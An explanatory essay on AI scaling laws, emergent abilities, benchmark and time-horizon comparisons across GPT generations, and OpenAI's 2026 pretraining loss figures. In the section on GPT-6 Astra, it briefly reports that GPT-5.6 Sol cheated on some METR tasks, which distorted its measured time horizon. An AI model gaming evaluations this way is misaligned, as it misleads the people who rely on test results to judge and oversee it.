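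Scaling a model and its training data together only works while there is more data to use. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model with one trillion parameters should train on about 21 trillion tokens, and one with ten trillion parameters on about 216 trillion. If the supply of text stops growing, the data term in the loss formula stops shrinking. By either set of constants, an infinitely large model trained on Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens would have a higher loss than a balanced model trained with 100 times Chinchilla's compute.

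The formula assumes that every token is new, but developers can train on the same text more than once, so it needs another term for repetition. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues worked out how repetition changes the law. According to the online guide *Scaling Laws*, they found that the returns from repeated text diminish predictably, until extra compute is better used on more parameters than on another pass through the data.

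### Lower loss and greater ability

The formula predicts loss, not ability, and there is no known loss at which a model can run a company or do original biology. Still, lower loss generally goes with greater ability. The published formula puts Chinchilla's loss only about 0.05 below Gopher's, yet Chinchilla did better on 51 of MMLU's 57 subjects. It did worse on four, including college mathematics, where it scored 32% to Gopher's 37%. *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks* (Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues, 2025) argues that performance on practical tasks scales reliably too. This is more plausible for an average over many tasks than for any single task, because an average hides reversals like the one in mathematics.

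Some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models get larger. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models don't have it and larger ones do, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. The paper gives dozens of examples, including a test of simple arithmetic on which GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and then improved sharply.

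One of their cases shows the risk of deciding too early that scaling won't solve a task. In a test called Word in Context, the model has to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be to blame. Google later beat chance with PaLM by scaling the same general design to 540 billion parameters.

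### Are the jumps real?

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that the jumps come from how researchers score the tests. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer, and the model gets credit only if every digit is right. If it gets each digit right 50% of the time, independently, it gets the whole answer right 3% of the time. At 80% per digit it scores 33%, and at 95% it scores 77%. As the model steadily improves at digits, its score stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues used scores that give partial credit, most of the jumps turned into smooth curves.

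Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They found that on six of their emergent tasks, loss was already improving while accuracy was still near chance. But they pointed out that jumps also occur on multiple-choice tasks, where the model doesn't have to get a long answer completely right.

Later work suggests that scoring explains many of the jumps but not all of them:

- *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models during training on two sets of exam questions. Even on smooth measures, such as the probability the model gave to the correct option, performance only took off once the loss fell below a certain level.
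- *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared small models that differed only in the random numbers used in training. On an addition task they fell into separate clusters, and they still did so on a smooth measure. For a skill like this, a larger model may simply have better odds of learning it.
- *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, objects to the test that Schaeffer and colleagues used for spotting jumps. Four models of increasing size that scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would not count as showing one.

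Who is right matters less for forecasting AGI than it might seem. Someone who needs a correct sum, or a legal brief in which every citation exists, gets little from a model that is usually right about each part. For them, the jump in usefulness is real even if the underlying improvement is smooth. If Schaeffer is right, a forecaster who tracks the right smooth measure could see the jump coming. But they would have to know which measure to track and how high it needs to get, and nobody knows either for an ability as broad as AGI. Wei and colleagues said that their loss measurements didn't let them predict when an ability would appear.

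### What "scaling has failed" could mean

People use this phrase for three quite different situations, with different consequences for the date of AGI.

**The loss curve bends.** In this failure, developers would add compute and data in the right proportions, but the loss would be higher than the formula predicts. Smaller gains from each extra FLOP would not count, because the formula already predicts them. Direct evidence would come from the measured loss of recent frontier models. Even a real bend could come from a bad training recipe. Models from 2020 to 2022, for example, fell short of what their compute could achieve, and the remedy was to train smaller models on more text.

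**Loss could keep falling without useful ability improving.** A model can lower its loss by getting better at predicting sports results and the wording of software licences. If most of what remains to be learned from text is like this, the formula could keep predicting loss accurately while the model got no better at research or management, and spending more on pretraining wouldn't help. Conversely, if post-training kept improving models, a slowdown in the fall of loss might delay AGI less than it seemed to.

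**The next step costs too much.** Suppose a training run costs $100 million. At constant prices, halving the reducible loss would cost about $5 billion using the refitted constants and $9 billion using the published ones. Halving it again would cost between $240 billion and $770 billion. The scaling law could continue to hold and still be useless, because nobody would pay for the larger training run. *When will language models be good enough?* compares this to supersonic airliners, which halved the time of a transatlantic flight but cost too much to build and fly. Most planes today still look like the Boeing 747, which was a side project while Boeing focused on building a supersonic airliner.

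A limit on cost weakens as chips get cheaper and training methods improve, unlike a limit on what models can learn from text. If training became ten times cheaper, the $5 billion run would cost $500 million, without a new paradigm or any change to the scaling law.

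## How big was the leap from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and has it happened again?

By measures of what models can do, the leap from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. GPT-6 Astra came out only 13 months after GPT-5 and added roughly two thirds of another such leap. But training compute probably didn't grow in the same way, so the second leap is weaker support for scaling laws than it seems. No one knows how many more leaps like these remain before AGI.

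### Training compute

GPT-3's training took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. OpenAI kept GPT-4's size and data secret, so Epoch AI had to estimate its compute. *From GPT-4 to AGI*, a 2024 essay from *Situational Awareness* by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, gives the estimates as 8 × 10²⁴ to 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is 27 to 133 times GPT-3's compute. GPT-3 had used about 75 times as much as GPT-2, and people came to expect an increase of about 100 times with each whole-number version of GPT.

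GPT-5 probably broke this pattern. OpenAI hasn't disclosed the model's training compute, but outside estimates put it below that of GPT-4.5, which came out six months earlier. Measured by training compute, the leap from GPT-3 to GPT-4 did not happen again.

Compute alone is a poor measure of progress because it doesn't reflect how well developers use it. Aschenbrenner noticed that GPT-4 cost customers about the same at launch as GPT-3 had, despite being far better. He inferred that perhaps half of the growth in effective compute (compute multiplied by gains in efficiency) came from better methods. This is crude, since companies set prices for many reasons. Training compute also excludes test-time compute, which a model uses when answering.

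### Benchmark points

Test scores measure what a model can do, but they can't go above 100%. GPT-3 scored about 44% on the MMLU exam questions and GPT-4 about 86%, a gain of 42 points that left at most 14 for later models. OpenAI's o3, which came out a few months before GPT-5, scored 93%. Progress on MMLU after GPT-4 therefore looks about a sixth as large as the progress before it, mostly because of the 100% limit.

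Epoch AI avoided the ceiling by using different tests for each leap. It chose tests that people in the field were citing at the time and that the older model struggled with, and it found large gains both times. This method can show that each leap was large but not which was larger, because a test that the older model fails always leaves the newer one plenty of room to improve.

A gain of five percentage points also removes a larger share of a model's errors when its score is already high. Going from 50% to 55% removes a tenth of the errors, while going from 90% to 95% removes half. For three of the tests, Epoch AI couldn't find a score for the original GPT-4 and used one from a later, better version, which slightly understates the gain to GPT-5.

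### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) joins many tests into one long scale, so that researchers can compare models that never took the same test. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. It assumes that a model's score on a test follows this formula:

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x)

C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores on that test rise with capability. If α is 1, a model scores 50% when its capability equals the test's difficulty, 73% when its capability is one unit higher, and 99.3% when it is five units higher. Near 100%, a big difference in capability hardly changes the score.

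Models that took both an old test and a new one make it possible to compare the tests' difficulty. Suppose a model scores 90% on the old test and 20% on the new one, and α is 1 for both. Then its capability is 2.2 units above the old test's difficulty and 1.4 below the new one's, so the new test is 3.6 units harder. A computer finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the scores at once. The 2025 version used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 tests. The fit uses no release dates or compute figures, so the method doesn't force newer models to score higher.

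The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. GPT-4 scores 126. The oldest point of comparison is InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, which scores about 105. So the leap from InstructGPT to GPT-4 was about 21 points, and the leap from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was 24.

InstructGPT's score has wide error bars. The leap to GPT-4 would be 26 points if InstructGPT's true score were 100, but only 16 if it were 110, so we can't tell from ECI which leap was bigger. InstructGPT also had post-training that the original 2020 GPT-3 lacked, so the leap to GPT-4 would probably be larger if measured from the original model.

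According to Epoch AI, a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. This depends on the assumed formula, because a differently shaped curve might fit the scores about as well and rank the models in nearly the same order, but with different gaps between them. A single number also doesn't show specialisation. Ho and colleagues found that several Claude models did better at programming than expected from their overall capability, and worse on a test that involved images.

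### The time horizon

METR's time horizon has units that people understand, which ECI lacks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the group measures it:

1. METR hires professionals with about five years' experience, on average, to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. A task's length is the average time of the successful attempts.
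2. The AI model tries each task six times, and software scores the results.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve passes through 50%.

The curve assumes that each doubling of a task's length cuts the odds of success by the same proportion. GPT-5's time horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. A curve through both points cuts the odds by about 43% per doubling, which gives GPT-5 roughly a 36% chance of completing a four-and-a-half-hour task.

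Using METR's figures, Epoch AI found that the 50% time horizon grew 36-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 25-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Working backwards from GPT-5's time horizon gives about five and a half minutes for GPT-4 and about nine seconds for GPT-3.

A two-hour time horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and AI agents usually finish them much faster. The even chance of success applies across tasks of that length, not to each one. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are those of a newcomer to the project, so an employee who already knew the code would often be quicker.

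A tenfold increase in time horizon is harder to achieve at some task lengths than at others. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 of METR's tasks and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than 2-minute ones. Outside that range, difficulty rises steadily with each doubling in length. Counting all doublings equally therefore overstates GPT-5's gain more than GPT-4's. The leap from GPT-3 to GPT-4 took about 5.2 doublings, of which 3.7 fell outside that range. The leap from GPT-4 to GPT-5 took about 4.6, of which only 2.2 did. By this measure GPT-4 was the bigger advance, although the total increases look similar, at 36-fold for GPT-4 and 25-fold for GPT-5.

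The ratios are still more reliable than the time horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error in the human times could shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

### Why GPT-5 disappointed people

GPT-5 was a big improvement on GPT-4 but only a small one on the models that came just before it. When it came out, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, compared GPT-5's time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes with the previous record of 1 hour 50 minutes, set by xAI's Grok 4. At 80% success, the record had gone from 20 minutes to 25. One reader called the 25-minute figure strong evidence against *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very rapid progress, and couldn't see any model reaching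 eight times GPT-5's time horizon that year. None did, but by the end of April 2026 a model had reached three hours at 80% success, about seven times GPT-5's figure.

The capability estimates from Ho and colleagues, in the units they used before Epoch AI stretched the scale, show where the gains came:

| OpenAI model | Estimated capability | Share of the leap from GPT-4 to GPT-5 completed |
|---|---|---|
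| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 1.77 | 16% |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 | 47% |
| o1 | 2.28 | 65% |
| o3 | 2.51 | 87% |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 100% |

For someone who had been using o3, GPT-5 brought only the last 13% of the leap. Someone who had only used GPT-4o could get most of it in one day by running GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting. GPT-4 made a stronger first impression because so much of the improvement came with its release. On many school and professional exams, GPT-3.5 scored well below the median person, and less than a year later GPT-4 scored near the top.

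Many users also had no tasks hard enough to show the difference. GPT-4 could already answer most everyday questions, so they could easily miss progress in competition mathematics or long programming jobs. This still happens with newer models. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks that Claude Fable 5.2 is not noticeably better than Claude Opus 5.5 for most purposes, and recommends Fable 5.2 for difficult, complex or long tasks.

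GPT-5 did not show whether scaling up pretraining still worked, which was a better reason for disappointment than people's impressions of the model. It would have been a good test if it had used 100 times GPT-4's training compute, but pretraining seems to have grown much less than that, and a large part of the gain came from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. The leap happened again, but through different methods, which could have their own limits.

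So GPT-5 supports the premise that another large leap was possible. It is weak evidence that scaling laws make such leaps predictable, because OpenAI made most of the improvement over GPT-4 by other means. The total improvement since GPT-4 shows how fast AI is improving, but forecasting whether progress will continue requires knowing what produced each part of that improvement.

### From GPT-5 to GPT-6 and its rivals

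OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that the model scored 166 on ECI, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. It scored a record 170 on the mathematics tests alone. On software engineering it scored 164, behind Fable 5.1's 167.

| | GPT-3 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to GPT-5 | GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra |
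|---|---|---|---|
| Time between releases | 33 months | 29 months | 13 months |
| Growth in training compute | 27 to 133 times | Undisclosed, probably far below 100 times | Undisclosed |
| Gain on ECI | About 21 points, from InstructGPT | 24 points | 16 points |
| Growth in 50% time horizon | 36 times | 25 times | Roughly 18 times, using newer tasks |

The gain from GPT-5 to Astra was smaller than the earlier leaps, but progress was faster, at 1.2 ECI points a month compared with 0.8 between GPT-4 and GPT-5. It was also slightly ahead of a published forecast. In late 2025, Ho and colleagues estimated that the best models were improving by about 13 ECI points a year (0.55 in their own units). At that rate, the best model of September 2026 would have scored about 164.

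Like GPT-5, Astra was a modest step for a new version number. It scored 4 ECI points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, a quarter of the total gain since GPT-5. It also gained 6 points on a separate index from Artificial Analysis (2026), where it tied with Fable 5.1 at 53. OpenAI reports that the score on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, rose from 65.7% to 72.6%, while the time per task fell from about 75 minutes to 40. The gain was more striking on ARC-AGI-3, which tests models on unfamiliar games. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation is quoted on OpenAI's launch page calling Astra a "meaningful step change".

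The last entry in the table is the least certain, because METR had nearly run out of hard tasks. In May 2026 it warned that it could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that only 5 of its 228 tasks took people that long. GPT-5.6 Sol also cheated on some of the tasks. If METR counted the cheating as failure, the model's time horizon was about 11 hours. If it left those attempts out, the figure was 71 hours, and if it counted them as successes, more than 270. The highest figure is 24 times the lowest, so how METR scored cheating changed the estimate about as much as the leap from GPT-4 to GPT-5 did. METR did not endorse any of the three figures.

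On 20 November, METR published new measurements using more open-ended and much longer tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). According to Faisal (2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*), models such as Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length is doubling every 3.6 months. The 18-fold growth in the table is based on a 40-hour week.

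Models did much worse when the work called for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Progress has been fastest where a computer can check the work, as in mathematics.

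Epoch AI found a similar gap when it tried models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The best two, Fable 5.1 and Astra, met 65% of the marking criteria on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results for six models, including the two new leaders on ECI. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

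In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that extrapolated time horizons are far too long for real research. Using ECI scores, he projected that on 1 September the best model could complete 26.7-hour tasks with 80% success. OpenAI's central estimate from work inside the company implies about 12 minutes, so the projection was 133 times as long. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because some of the tasks that staff give them may be impossible, whereas METR mostly uses tasks that a person has completed. But impossible tasks seem unlikely to explain most of the gap.

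### Would one more leap be enough?

Aschenbrenner made the best-known version of the argument in 2024. He compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student, and attributed the four years of progress between them to more compute, more efficient methods, and "unhobbling", his term for fixing obvious handicaps, for example by giving a model tools or letting it reason step by step. He expected effective compute to grow another 100,000-fold by the end of 2027, about as much as it had between GPT-2 and GPT-4. He argued that a second jump of that size would take models from the level of a high-school student to something like that of an expert with a PhD, and concluded that it was "strikingly plausible" that models could do an AI researcher's job by 2027.

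His compute forecast was somewhat optimistic even by his own numbers. He estimated that compute and efficiency each grow by half an order of magnitude a year, which together makes a 10,000-fold increase over four years. Reaching 100,000-fold would require compute to grow about 1,000-fold, which he called plausible, rather than the 100-fold he thought very likely.

Benjamin Todd made a more cautious case in 2025. He also expected the growth in effective compute from GPT-2 to GPT-4 to be repeated by around 2028, but he put more weight on reasoning models and on the trend in time horizons. If that trend held, AI would be completing projects of several weeks by 2028. He thought such systems might satisfy many people's definitions of AGI, and that the exact definition mattered less than whether they could speed up AI research. The time horizon is a working week as of late 2026 and is doubling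 every 3.6 months, so it is on course to reach several weeks before 2028.

Both arguments assume that equal jumps on a scale are equal steps toward AGI, but whether two jumps are equal depends on the scale. The time horizon grew by about five minutes from GPT-3 to GPT-4, by more than two hours from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and by roughly 38 hours from GPT-5 to Astra. Each leap was much larger than the one before in hours, but smaller as a ratio. On ECI the leaps were 21, 24 and 16 points. These are largely the same progress in different units, since a gain of 5 ECI points went with roughly a doubling of the time horizon when Epoch AI launched the index. To choose between the scales, a forecaster would need to know which one tracks the distance to AGI, and no one has established what score on either would correspond to AGI.

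The comparison with a growing child makes the assumption seem safer than it is, because AI models improve less evenly than children do. A child who learns algebra is also getting better at remembering last week and judging which problems are worth working on. But GPT-5 was no better than GPT-4 at storing long-term memories, one of the ten parts of AGI as Hendrycks and colleagues define it. If AGI requires every part, another leap of the same size could fail to improve the missing ones. It could also fix exactly those parts, in which case AGI might require less than a full leap.

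METR put GPT-2's time horizon at about two seconds, and GPT-4's was roughly 165 times as long. Astra's is more than 400 times as long as GPT-4's. By that measure, the jump Aschenbrenner expected by the end of 2027 had happened by September 2026. Astra can finish a week of well-defined programming, but it can't design a test that METR would use. Aschenbrenner's prediction about AI researchers still has a year to come true.

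ECI scores support a similar conclusion about the 5-to-20-year range. Models gained 40 points between GPT-4 and Astra, nearly twice the gain from GPT-3 to GPT-4. At the 2020 to 2023 pace, that much progress would have taken until about 2028, the near end of Hinton and Bengio's range. Yet even Ethan Mollick, a business professor who was greatly impressed by Fable 5.2, calls it only "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI".

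## Has pretraining kept improving since GPT-4?

Pretraining has improved since GPT-4, but very unevenly. OpenAI's base models got little better at predicting text between March 2023 and the end of 2025, with one large and expensive exception, and then improved quickly in 2026. Outsiders couldn't see the figures at the time, so they argued about whether pretraining had "hit a wall". The argument mattered for Hinton's and Bengio's forecasts of AGI between 2028 and 2043 (5 to 20 years from 2023), because "scaling" mostly meant bigger pretraining runs when they made them.

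### The "wall" debate

In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next big model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. The same month, Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start his own company, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. In a December conference talk, he predicted that pretraining as people knew it would end, because compute keeps growing but there is only one internet to train on.

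OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Andrej Karpathy, one of the company's founding researchers, estimated that it used about ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4, and found it a little better at everything in ways that were hard to point to. It cost developers 30 times as much per input token as GPT-4o. OpenAI's earlier o1, a model trained to reason at length, scored higher overall.

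By the refitted Chinchilla formula, ten times the compute removes only about a third of the reducible loss, so a modest gain from GPT-4.5 was not good evidence that scaling laws had failed. It still gave companies a good reason to use the next batch of chips for something other than pretraining. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* explains that post-training had been a small part of total training compute and that scaling it up brought huge returns, so companies put their limited compute there.

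Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, expected 2025 to be a year of reasoning models and diminishing returns from pretraining, according to Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*. As that title suggests, he didn't think the diminishing returns put AGI out of reach.

### OpenAI's loss figures

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replaced much of the guesswork with data by publishing the log-perplexity, or loss, of the company's base models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He wants AI companies to use log-perplexity as a shared measure when they agree on safety limits, and he thought this goal justified showing competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands.

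The series covers 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. OpenAI tested them all on the same code from its own codebase, which it had excluded from their training. The table's values come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the last column converts each loss into the typical probability the model assigned to the right next token.

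| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% |

These losses are far below Chinchilla's loss of about 1.9 on general text, but they aren't comparable because these losses are for code, which is easier to predict.

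*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to the series. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Another drop as large as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 would take 3.6 years at the earlier rate and six months at the later one.

The slow line makes the early years look steadier than they were. It falls by about 0.07 in total between late 2022 and February 2026, no more than the drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares individual models and finds little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Improvement resumed with GPT-5.3.

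By early 2025, the base models in everyday use had stopped improving, but GPT-4.5, a more expensive model, was an exception. According to Mowshowitz, it had about the same loss as GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than a year later. So the people who said in early 2025 that a bigger pretraining run still produced a better base model were right.

OpenAI may have been using its better methods to cut costs during the flat years. When GPT-4o came out in May 2024, developers paid a sixth of GPT-4's launch price per input token. A base model that predicts code as well as GPT-4 and costs much less to run is an advance, but it appears as no progress on Pachocki's graph.

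### How large is the improvement since GPT-4?

Loss fell by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and by another 0.15 from GPT-4 to the model that produced the new mathematics. The second drop is nearly twice the first, but the published values are rounded, so the true ratio could be anywhere from 1.6 to 2.3.

This ratio probably understates how much harder the later drop was to achieve, because loss gets harder to reduce as it approaches its floor. If the reducible loss follows a power law, we can compare the two drops in orders of magnitude of effective compute without knowing the exponent. The result still depends on the floor, and OpenAI hasn't published an estimate of it for this code. With a floor of zero, the later drop corresponds to 2.1 times as many orders of magnitude as the earlier one. The multiple rises to 2.6 with a floor of 0.5 and to 2.9 with a floor of 0.6.

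Even three of these drops might not add up to another leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The series has no figure for GPT-3, so the comparison starts from GPT-3.5, which was already a better model, and covers a smaller improvement than people usually have in mind.

It's also unclear what a given drop in loss will let a model do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk whom Mowshowitz quotes, pointed out that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki's expectation for 0.68 to 0.70 is therefore a kind of forecast with no track record. He may have seen internal results that support it, but OpenAI noticed the match between 0.76 and new mathematics only afterwards.

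Post-training further complicates the match between pretraining loss and capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and much of that gain came from reinforcement learning. A model with a loss of 0.76 but only 2023-era post-training might not have solved any famous problems.

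### Is the sudden fall real?

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worried that the graph's shape might be an artefact of how OpenAI measured loss. One of his objections was that the test consists entirely of code. Developers have put more and more code into their training data, so newer models could do better on this test without improving as much at predicting anything else.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, offers some evidence against this. He took 19 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and measured their base models' loss on web text, code and a mixture of other material. All the test data was newer than the models' training data. The three sets of losses correlated strongly, so the models would rank in much the same order on code as on web text.

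Ivanov's reply weakens Ord's objection but doesn't refute it. His models range from 8 billion to a trillion parameters, and a model a hundred times larger will usually predict both code and prose better. That alone would produce a strong correlation between the two, even if some developers had also shifted their training towards code. Ord's objection, however, is about changes over time within one company. OpenAI could largely settle it by publishing the same curve for newly written prose.

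The test set is also small, as OpenAI acknowledges. This matters less for comparing models, because they were all tested on the same code, so an unusually easy or difficult file shifts all the scores in the same direction. But a small sample from one company's codebase could still be unrepresentative of code in general.

A change of tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, could have distorted the flat part of the curve. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the published figures may not correct for it. The new tokenizer has a vocabulary about twice as large, so it tends to split the same text into fewer, longer tokens, which carry more information and are harder to predict. Suppose it needs 5% fewer tokens for OpenAI's code. A model as good as GPT-4 would have a loss of about 0.96 instead of 0.91. That increase would cancel out more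 than half of an improvement like the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

So if OpenAI didn't correct for the tokenizer switch, its base models improved more between 2023 and 2025 than the graph suggests. The switch can't explain the steep fall in 2026, because it happened two years earlier. Another tokenizer change in 2026 could explain it, but there's no evidence of one.

Mowshowitz doubts that the shape of OpenAI's loss curve is an artefact, though he allows that it could be. Anthropic's results also support the general improvement. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in December 2026. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) shows that Anthropic's loss has also fallen over time, which a quirk of OpenAI's test code couldn't have caused. But companies use different tokenizers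 and test data, so Anthropic's curve is much better evidence that pretraining still works than it is for a sevenfold acceleration at OpenAI.

### Why did progress speed up in 2026?

The acceleration may come from OpenAI applying a backlog of research all at once. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user called gw argues that OpenAI failed for two years to scale up pretraining, then solved its problems around March 2026 with a model code-named Spud. The company could then apply two years of accumulated research at once. It also had far more compute than its earlier pretraining runs had used, so it could do several larger runs in quick succession. gw estimates that five or six months passed between Spud and the pretraining behind GPT-6.2. That is enough time for this, since outsiders usually estimate that the largest runs take three to four months. gw argues that this should be the default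 explanation until someone rules it out, but doesn't claim it is definitely what happened.

OpenAI's statements fit this account. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described GPT-5.5 as the result of two years of research and "a beginning point", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"*. At the same launch, Pachocki called recent progress surprisingly slow and promised "extremely significant improvements in the medium term".

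One difficulty for the backlog explanation is that GPT-5.5 only matched GPT-4.5's loss. If GPT-5.5 was Spud, two years of research had brought OpenAI back to a loss it had already reached through sheer scale, though probably with a cheaper model this time. Most of the improvement beyond that loss came in the following months, from larger runs, further research improvements, or both.

How far to extrapolate depends heavily on the explanation. Both estimates here assume that the model with a loss of 0.76 dates from about September 2026. If loss keeps falling by 0.156 a year, it will enter Pachocki's range of 0.68 to 0.70 in early 2027. But if the 2026 gains came mostly from clearing a backlog, the average since GPT-4, about 0.043 a year, is a better guide to the underlying pace, and loss would reach that range in the first half of 2028. The recent trend is less than a year old, which is too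 short to show which explanation is right, but another year of data would probably be enough.

The backlog explanation is the safer assumption for now because it requires only delays and spare chips. Pachocki thinks a burst of fundamental advances in pretraining, comparable to the recent one in mathematics, could conceivably come as soon as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries.

### What the figures can't show about scaling laws

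Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, treats OpenAI's figures as confirming his argument of the past year that pretraining still works but has become boring. Pachocki plotted loss against the date. Raschka would still like to see the same losses plotted against training FLOP, which is the graph needed to test scaling laws.

Because the axis is missing, readers can't tell from the published curve whether the scaling law held. Suppose the floor for OpenAI's code is 0.5 and reducible loss shrinks with compute as in the refitted Chinchilla formula. Going from 0.91 to 0.76 would then take about 13 times as much effective compute. The law held if OpenAI used 13 times the compute and the same methods, but failed badly if it used 1,000 times the compute.

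The improvement would also look the same if OpenAI had used no extra compute and got all of it from better methods and data. Epoch AI had this problem when it compared 231 older language models by date and size. Its paper *Algorithmic progress in language models* explains that models had become larger and better designed at the same time, so the trend alone didn't show how much each change had contributed.

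Estimates of how fast efficiency improves vary enough to change the answer. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates, all roughly three- or fourfold a year. At threefold a year, efficiency would have grown 47-fold between GPT-4's release and September 2026, far more than the 13-fold in the example. But *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* estimates only 1.6-fold a year, from small-scale experiments that hold data and model size fixed. At that rate the gain is about fivefold, and extra compute or better data would have to supply the rest.

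### Better data or better models?

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) tried to separate the two kinds of efficiency gain. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building and training a model and a public collection of training text. They then trained small models with different combinations of recipe and text, such as an old recipe with new text.

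The researchers couldn't compare these models by loss, because models trained on different text have different advantages on any test text. Instead they used the average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions, and calculated how much less compute a model needed to reach the same score with each improvement. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better data had the same effect as 12 times the compute, and six years of better model recipes had the same effect as 3.7 times.

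The two kinds of improvement were mostly independent, so a new recipe helped about as much with old text as with new. If the gains multiply, the combined gain is 44-fold over six years, or about 1.9-fold a year.

In 2019, the standard public pretraining dataset was about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025, developers were starting from scrapes of the whole internet and using trained classifiers to select the text most likely to improve a model.

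GPT-4's training took at least 800,000 times as much compute as these experiments, and Patel and Han give good reasons to expect a different balance at that scale:

- A small model has little capacity, so every bad page displaces something useful. A large model has room to spare and may learn more from a bigger, messier collection.
- Strict filtering leaves less text, so a large model would have to train on the same pages dozens of times, which works worse than using more text of lower average quality.
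- Many improvements to models don't save compute at small scale. They keep very large runs from breaking down, or from running out of memory, and a test at 10¹⁹ FLOP gives them almost no credit.

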